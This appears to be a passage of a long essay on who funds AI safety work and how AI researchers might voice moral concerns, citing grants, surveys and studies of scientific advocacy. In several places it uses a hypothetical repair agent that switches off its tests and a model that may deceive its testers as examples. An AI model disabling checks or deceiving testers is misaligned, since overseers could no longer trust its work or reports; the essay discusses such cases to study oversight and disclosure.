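- Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) announced its first round, and Cummings (2026), in *Humanity AI's First $18M*, reported that the ten had pledged $500 million.

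| Funder | Latest sum | Reason, in its own words | Examples of what it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | On track for over $1 billion in 2026 | "transformative AI may arrive soon, and the world isn’t ready for it" | Alignment research, control of untrustworthy models, data on AI progress |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Ensuring AI systems "reliably act as we intend them to" | More than 60 research projects |
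| OpenAI Foundation | $50 million for communities in October 2026 | "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | 163 local nonprofits, including arts groups and news organisations |
| Humanity AI | Over $18 million | Ensuring that AI "serves the public good" | Public meetings in libraries, pressure on technology companies |

Humanity AI's grants closely match its stated reason for making them. According to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, Humanity AI gave $500,000 to TechEquity to hold the technology industry accountable and $3 million to a project on how communities can have a say in AI. An engineer would struggle to state a failure rate for either of these goals. Most of Coefficient Giving's largest grants went to technical research or measurement. It awarded more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research,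 which studies how to get useful work safely out of models that may be trying to deceive their users. It also awarded $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI.

The OpenAI Foundation's mission is so broad that it gives little indication of what the foundation will fund. Its priorities include disease research and "AI Resilience", its programme for reducing risks. It also pays local arts groups to explore AI, without requiring them to use it. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), a machine-written article on the Chinese site Sina Finance, reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants in the first eight months of 2026. The article doesn't break down the total, so it doesn't show how much went to safety.

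The sums also vary widely. Coefficient Giving's biggest grant, $160 million for a new alignment laboratory called Resolution, is almost nine times Humanity AI's whole first round and about as much as the extra £120 million for Britain's institute. According to Resolution's launch post, its founders include Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, and others from the institute's alignment team. The British government had paid to build up that team, part of which then left for the privately funded laboratory.

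The team's departure may also have affected the Alignment Project. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) promised a second round of grants, but the project's website now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. Ministers still backed the subject in June, when one told the House of Lords, according to Westminster Brief, that they were supporting alignment "in particular".

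### Money for campaigns

The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023 and a ban in 2025, pays for campaigns as well as research. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It therefore doesn't need AI companies' money and can call for a ban without losing a sponsor.

Both sides also raised money for the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes a patchwork of strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Marc Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both sides continued to raise money afterwards.

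A funder might prefer research to campaigning even if it regards the danger from AI as a moral wrong, because opponents can cancel out an advertisement for a safety law with one of their own but cannot buy a result that invalidates a sound proof. American tax law also favors research, because it forbids charities to support candidates and limits their lobbying. Foundations that give mostly to laboratories may be doing so simply because the law makes it easy.

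### Do technical grants speed up AI?

Some campaigners think much of the money for technical safety research does harm. They argue that the research makes AI products more useful, trains people whom the companies then hire, and lets executives reassure regulators. Their standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it, partly as safety work, to train programs that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy itself gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, has argued that developing it sped up AI only modestly and was worth doing.

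This criticism applies less to the newer grants, but it still applies. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* rules out large training runs. The laboratory will pay for AI models to help with proofs, so some of the grant will probably go to AI companies. But it also competes with those companies for staff, and Coefficient Giving openly encourages their employees to leave and start safety projects. A grant that takes a skilled researcher out of an AI company may slow that company down a little.

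Some safety work depends on the companies more directly. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. A laboratory that relied on such credits would be unlikely to campaign to shut down the companies that gave them.

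Groups such as PauseAI want donors to fund public pressure for a halt instead. Critics usually reply that a pause achieves nothing unless researchers use the time to solve the technical problem. To illustrate what each side is assuming, suppose companies will be able to build superintelligence in 5 years and researchers will need 10 to learn how to align it.

| | Superintelligence arrives | Alignment solved | Years of danger |
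|---|---|---|---|
| No extra money | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 |
| Technical grants, which also speed up AI slightly | Year 4.5 | Year 7 | 2.5 |
| Five-year pause, research continues | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0 |
| Five-year pause, research stops too | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 |

Technical grants help in this example because they bring alignment forward by three years and superintelligence by only six months. If the numbers were reversed, the grants would do harm. The reply to PauseAI is correct about the last row, but few campaigners want alignment research to stop. Even a pause that solved nothing would give everyone five more years.

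It is harder to say whether alignment research can progress during a pause. Resolution's researchers think AI models have only recently become good enough to contribute to alignment theory. A pause would delay alignment too if researchers need much better models to finish the work, but it would give them time to use today's models if those are good enough. A ban would also need technical work, such as developing ways to check how much computing power a company is using, which the AI companies' staff asked for in July.

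The grant to Resolution could strengthen the case for a ban, because the laboratory says it will look for "evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard" as well as solutions. A convincing proof that nobody could align a certain kind of system would help campaigners for a ban more than another petition would.

### Does the reason come before the money?

Funders may choose reasons that justify what they already wanted to fund, much as Reagan's moral case for missile defence gave an existing lobby a better argument. Coefficient Giving attributes its faster spending mainly to the possibility that powerful AI will arrive within a few years, but the head of its AI and biosecurity grants also thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if powerful AI arrived much later. The funder's total giving rose by more than 50 percent in 2025, and it is also expanding its work on global health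 and farm animals, so part of the growth in AI grants comes from having more money.

Judging by the Alignment Project, the stated reason for funding seems to matter little for purely technical work. Its backers include Microsoft, several charities, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, both of which kept "safety" in their names. They all paid for the same research, though the British government justified the project by the need for public trust and OpenAI by the need for ideas from outside the leading companies. Bias, which is harder to present as a security problem, did lose its place when the British institute's mandate changed.

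Internal records would be better evidence than press releases. If the British institute turned down proposals on discrimination after February 2025 that the same staff would have accepted a year earlier, the new mandate changed what it funded. If it had rarely funded such work before, the ministers were describing what it already did. Researchers could also compare it over the same period with the Canadian institute, whose name did not change.

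A funder could test the effect on its reviewers directly. Applicants would write two cover pages for each proposal, one about a duty to the people at risk and one about a technical fault, and each reviewer would see one of them at random. If reviewers approved 20 percent of proposals with one page and 30 percent with the other, the funder would need about

$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}{0.1^2} = 300$$

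reviews of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is probably feasible for several funders working together, and the proposals themselves would stay the same. It would not show why a government or a billionaire set up the fund in the first place.

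## Whether AI researchers should speak of duty

A researcher applying for a grant has to decide whether to write about the people at risk or the fault in the system. The same decision comes up with colleagues, managers and journalists, and what persuades one audience may put off another.

### Colleagues

In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductions to AI safety to 28 randomly chosen researchers who had published at three leading machine-learning conferences. Participants rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces by machine-learning researchers to philosophical ones. Their favourite was *More is different for AI*, a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley. A talk on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which people in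 AI safety circles admired, came last. Participants complained about philosophical arguments, speculation and a focus on fear, and asked for experimental evidence.

Steinhardt wrote about this split himself. He thought engineers and philosophers agreed that AI systems with the wrong objectives were a growing problem. Engineers based this on existing products such as Facebook's recommender system, while philosophers relied on conceptual arguments and were more confident that the problem could threaten humanity's existence.

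The pilot doesn't show that AI researchers dislike talk of duty, because the least popular pieces were analyses of how AI could go wrong, not appeals to conscience. The closest thing to an appeal was probably an essay by Sam Bowman, a language researcher, on why more of his colleagues should engage with AI safety. It tied for second most popular with a talk by Gates, who ran the study. Participants may have rated the talk highly out of politeness to Gates, but they had no such reason to favor Bowman's essay.

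One reader objected that the ratings measured how much people liked a text, which may have little to do with whether it convinced them to take the risk seriously. Steinhardt's four posts barely discuss the risk until the last one. Another reader, commenting on a second posting of the results, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, hoped for texts that would both persuade these researchers and state the most pressing concerns directly.

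Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside gave similar advice in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts. They wanted to turn safety into ordinary machine-learning research, with problems that people could measure and solve bit by bit. One such problem was honest AI. They cared about it because a model that can deceive people could hide its plans until nobody could stop it, but they noted that machine-learning researchers would readily accept the idea of "faithful outputs". In the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks explained that he wanted many people to join in because safety needed a rapid build-up of small improvements, which a few researchers "with the purest intentions" could not produce.

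Both pieces of advice date from before ChatGPT, when few machine-learning researchers worked on safety. Opinion has since shifted. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and found broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks deserved a higher priority. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who answered questions about 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They thought that if AI development continued as usual, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a very expensive cyber-attack would count, and the result is only weak evidence about extinction.

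The experts gave AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies the most responsibility for dealing with the risks. A researcher who tells colleagues that their company has a duty to protect the public is repeating what many experts already believe. Telling a particular colleague to stop doing a particular job is harder, and there is no good evidence on how AI researchers react to that.

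### Managers

Employees who want a manager to take up a cause tend to avoid moral language. Mayer (2016), in *Ethics By Design*, called this habit "moral muteness"; earlier researchers had found it in managers too. Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019), in *The money or the morals*, tested whether avoiding moral language is a good strategy, using three surveys of people at work and one experiment in which participants read an invented scenario. The causes included environmental protection, health care and poverty. An attempt counted as successful if the manager spent time on the cause, according to the Center for Positive Organizations' *Fostering social change at work takes more than money*.

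Moral language worked better than economic language, especially when employees tied it to the company's own values or mission. In an earlier version of the research, which had five studies, the business case had no effect. Managers seem to have acted because they expected to feel guilty otherwise, not because the argument inspired them. In an article for Rice Business, Scott Sonenshein, one of the researchers, recommends listening to what the company tells itself and others about its values and echoing that.

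At the company with the faulty repair agent, an employee could warn a manager that customers will leave if they find out about the switched-off tests. Going by these studies, the employee would do better to say that the company promises its customers tested software and isn't giving it to them.

However, a company can support a campaign against poverty without changing what it sells, but withdrawing its best-selling agent could ruin it. The surveys also covered real attempts at work, where employees with sympathetic managers may have felt freer to use moral language. If so, the managers' sympathy explains part of the success. A moral argument is worth trying inside an AI company, but the more it threatens the main product, the less these studies can predict whether it will work.

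### Staying or leaving

Employees who fail to persuade their managers can keep arguing or resign. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options voice and exit in a 1970 book. He pointed out that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organisation can lose its best critics when it needs them.

Someone who resigns can speak more freely. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. Leaving can also make a warning more believable. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research finding that people trust speakers more when they seem to act against their own interests. Jacob Coxon had this advantage when he gave up his Anthropic shares.

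Acting on a sense of duty can cost researchers a lot of money. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take back shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he thought it would cost his family about 85 percent of its wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists reported it.

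Employees who stay know what the company is currently doing, while a former employee's knowledge goes out of date. They can also confirm what a former colleague has said, as three of Coxon's colleagues did. But they have to protect confidential information, and may lose their jobs if a manager decides they have gone too far. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some people who report catastrophic risks from AI, but it mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming has less protection.

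### The public

Many scientists fear that they will lose the public's trust if they campaign. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this in summer 2014 with more than 1,200 American adults, in an experiment described in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017). Each participant read about an invented scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him, which ranged from a plain finding about carbon dioxide to a call for a specific policy. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes even this loss as slight.

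With about 200 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed smaller losses of credibility. It also tested only very mild advocacy. Participants didn't see Dr Wilson at a rally or in a video, and he accused nobody of doing wrong. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, by one of the researchers, adds that conservatives found him less credible whether he campaigned or not, and that a woman or a nonwhite scientist might have had less freedom to campaign than an older white man.

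Beall and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that experiment, tested more topics in late 2015. They gave 2,453 Americans a short excerpt from a newspaper article in which Dr Wilson described a danger. In some versions he also proposed a law that few people would object to, and in others a more divisive one. For flu, the mild law called for signs about hand-washing, and the divisive one required everyone to get a yearly flu shot.

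Calling for compulsory flu shots lowered the scientist's credibility by 0.38 on an eight-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the divisive proposal on severe weather raised it by 0.26, and the divisive proposals on climate change and marijuana made no clear difference. The mild proposals raised his credibility on severe weather and climate change. Beall, Myers and colleagues found errors in their data and replaced some of the figures in *Correction* (2019), but every significant result remained significant.

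Party politics did far more damage to trust. In October 2020, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reported an experiment conducted with 4,260 Americans the following summer. Half of them read a summary of the endorsement, and the others read about the journal's new visual design. Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and American scientists in general slightly less. When Zhang then offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, about 23 percent of these Trump supporters asked for *Nature*'s, compared with 37 percent of those who had read about the design. The endorsement hardly raised Biden supporters' trust in the journal, and there was little sign that it changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

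| What the scientist or journal did | Effect on credibility |
|---|---|
| Called for action on climate change without naming a policy | No detectable change |
| Called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal power plants | No detectable change |
| Called for more nuclear power plants | Slight fall |
| Called for compulsory flu shots | Fell by about 0.27 standard deviations |
| Endorsed Biden | Among Trump supporters, trust in *Nature*'s knowledge fell by 0.85 standard deviations |

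Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had endorsed someone. A researcher with a reputation for neutrality may therefore have more to lose than a known campaigner.

The public does not generally object to scientists taking part in politics. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023 for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Trust averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. Only 23 percent disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, and 83 percent wanted scientists to communicate with the public.

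These answers are about scientists in general, and people may trust staff at AI companies less. Earlier research that Beall and colleagues cite found that people trust scientists with university funding more than those with private funding. The survey of 68 countries also found that people who thought scientists put too much effort into military technology trusted scientists less. This may matter as AI companies take on defence work.

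Judging by the experiments, an AI researcher who calls for independent safety tests, which most Americans support, probably risks little. Calling for a ban on a popular product could hurt her credibility more, and endorsing a candidate could also hurt it, even if the candidate has the better AI policy. But all this concerns policies, and nobody seems to have measured how an AI researcher's credibility changes when she says that her own employer is doing wrong.

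### The case for speaking of duty

In December 2015, the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway gave an invited lecture to the main association of researchers in his field, which he published as *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*. Two years earlier, Edward Snowden had revealed how much of the world's communication the American government was collecting. Rogaway thought cryptography had failed by doing so little to prevent mass surveillance. He argued that researchers have a duty to promote the social good as well as to avoid doing harm, and that this duty comes partly from belonging to a profession.

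Phillip Rogaway's main argument in "The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work" was that cryptography can't be neutral because it changes who has power over whom. One of his examples was identity-based encryption, in which an email address can serve as the key that locks a message. This saves people from looking up each other's keys, but a central authority has to issue the keys that unlock messages, and could use them to read everyone's mail. Researchers tended to treat this as a technical detail. Alignment research raises a similar question, because a model that reliably does what its owner intends gives its owner more power, and whether that is good depends on the owner.

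Rogaway also turned the duty into technical work. He wanted encryption with keys many gigabytes long, so that a spy who broke into a computer could not quietly copy the key. He and two colleagues published a design the next year. He advised researchers to think twice before taking military money and to choose problems by asking whom the answers would help.

The lecture does not seem to have hurt him, since he shared the Levchin Prize for practical cryptography a month later. But he was an established professor who could choose his own problems, and a junior employee at an AI company would take a bigger risk by giving the same speech.

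Engineers' codes of ethics make the duty more specific. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States tells engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public." In practice, it requires them to:

- tell their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, when someone overrules their judgement and this endangers life or property;
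- refuse to sign plans that don't meet engineering standards, and withdraw from the project and notify the authorities if the client insists;
- keep their employer's information confidential unless the law or the code itself requires them to disclose it;
- speak in public only on matters they understand, and say so if an interested party is paying them.

The code calls for reports and refusals, but not for joining a campaign or calling colleagues immoral. Its phrase "appropriate authority" is a problem for AI because most countries have no regulator that could act on a report about a dangerous model. The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, goes further. Under that code, members should consider whistleblowing if their leaders ignore a risk, and a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict must be reassessed often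 as it evolves in use, or it should not be deployed. Read strictly, the rule on unpredictable systems could cover every advanced AI model. But the society can do little more than expel a member, and people can work at an AI company without joining the society. American states license civil engineers, but in 2019 the country's licensing body dropped its exam for software engineers because so few people took it.

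A clear duty and a clear warning may not be enough to prevent a disaster. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, wrote to a vice-president in July 1985 that a faulty seal could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". On the night before the *Challenger* launch in January 1986, he and other engineers argued that it was too cold for the seals. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle broke apart, killing seven people. Boisjoly had combined a moral warning with technical evidence, but the data on cold weather were thin, and the managers wanted proof that the launch was unsafe. After he testified to the official inquiry, some colleagues shunned him, and he left the company. Two years later he won an award from the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

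### What it can cost

Climate scientists have argued over this longer than AI researchers have. *Advocacy defending science or destroying it*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, reports that some fear campaigning will compromise their impartiality or invite accusations that they are abusing their authority. Others think they have a duty to warn the public and that doing so defends the credibility of science. Individuals can also change their minds. A researcher writing for the University of Colorado recalled the argument that getting involved in "impure" activities damages academics, but by 2020 thought the scale of climate change called for more advocacy.

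Talk of duty can also shame colleagues. Experiments on vegetarians and meat eaters suggest that people resent those who seem to be judging them. Such resentment could harm an AI team, whose members need to report their mistakes to one another. If safety researchers treat everyone who trains models as complicit, the people who train models may stop inviting them to meetings. Hendrycks similarly warned that the AI safety field would not grow if its members sneered at people who worked on problems of immediate use.

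Appeals to duty may persuade the most conscientious staff to leave an AI company. Suppose nine people vote on whether to release a model, and five of them want to delay it. If one of the five resigns because they think working there is wrong, and the company appoints someone who favours release, the vote changes from 5–4 for delay to 5–4 for release. The resignation could still do more good than harm if it leads to a law or persuades others not to join, and the changed vote matters less if executives would have ignored it. But anyone who urges conscientious staff to leave should have some idea of who will replace them.

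Speaking of duty can blur the line between findings and values too, even for a careful researcher. Suppose her tests hint that a model deceives its testers, and she puts the probability that the hint is right at $p$. A public warning does harm $C$ if it is a false alarm, and silence does harm $L$ if the danger is real. On average, warning people does less harm than silence if

$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

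If a researcher thinks a missed danger would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, she should warn people once the probability that a model is dangerous exceeds 1 percent. If she thinks it would be only 4 times as bad, she should wait until the probability exceeds 20 percent. Two researchers who agree that the probability is 5 percent can therefore disagree about whether to call the model dangerous. Readers who see only the word "dangerous" can't tell how much of that judgment is based on the tests and how much on the researcher's view of what is at stake.

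### Is it dishonest to choose a framing for its effect?

Everyone who explains something leaves things out. A doctor can describe an operation differently to a child and to another doctor without deceiving either. An omission becomes a problem when the speaker knows that the listener would decide differently if told about it.

Two publications co-written by Hendrycks are a good test case. In 2021, he and three colleagues published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which set out research problems for academics. The next year, in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, he and Woodside acknowledged that much of that audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. They then explained how each of a similar set of problems bore on that risk.

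The paper doesn't seem to have harmed a researcher who took up one of its problems to make driverless cars more reliable, since the work would help with that anyway. A student who chose a doctoral topic because of the paper might reasonably have wanted to know about the larger cause behind it. Hendrycks and Woodside did publish that motive under their own names, where the student could find it. They also discussed the objection that "alignment" should have nothing to do with ethics because ethics would intimidate technical researchers. If the aim is to make a system act ethically, leaving out ethics to recruit engineers would hide what they were being asked to build.

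Moral framing can mislead as well. A researcher who puts the chance of a disaster at 2 percent but says that the companies are going to kill everyone is saying something she doesn't believe. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider said in a 1989 magazine interview that scientists who want to move the public feel pressure to offer frightening scenarios and say little about their doubts, and that each has to find a balance between being effective and being honest. He then added, "I hope that means being both," a sentence his critics often leave out.

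A researcher can check herself by imagining each audience reading what she told the others. If her colleagues would learn from her campaign speech that she thinks their work is wicked, or the public would learn from her internal memo that she is far more frightened than she admits, she has done more than adapt her wording. Coxon accused AI executives of this when he said they were calm with the press and afraid in private.

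### Findings, judgements and who should voice them

One compromise is to report findings and leave judgements to others. The policy researcher Roger Pielke distinguished scientists who only supply facts from advocates, who argue for one policy, and "honest brokers", who set out a range of policies. An AI researcher acting as an honest broker would describe what would happen under a pause, under stricter tests and under no new rules, and let voters choose. This protects her credibility, but it can also let her avoid saying something she believes people need to hear.

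She could instead give both her technical findings and her moral judgments, and label each. She might write that the repair agent switched off tests in one run out of fifty, that she expects the rate to rise with harder tasks, and that she thinks it is wrong to sell the agent without telling customers about this. Readers who reject the last claim can still use the first two. For the model that may deceive its testers, she would publish the 5 percent estimate along with her reason for considering that risk too high.

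An experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, which Beall and colleagues cite, offers some support for this approach. People who expected climate scientists to inform them trusted an informative message more than a persuasive one, while among people who expected persuasion, a persuasive message increased trust. So a researcher who says she is about to argue for something may lose less trust than one who includes an argument in a report without warning. But Simon Donner, a climate scientist who commented on Kotcher's experiment, warned scientists not to take it as "a green light" to say anything without thinking about the consequences.

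A third possibility is for researchers to measure the risks and campaigners to make the moral case. Each group can then do what it is good at, and a company that would never invite a protester in may still let an outside researcher test its models. This fails if nobody makes the moral case. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the AI safety field left a gap in public debate by working behind the scenes for years, and that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals are now filling it.

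The roles of campaigner and researcher also can't be fully separated. Campaigners need researchers to correct them when they exaggerate, which is awkward for a researcher who agrees with their cause. Some duties also stay with whoever has the knowledge. A campaigner can demand that companies disclose dangerous faults, but only someone who saw the repair agent switch off its tests can report it.
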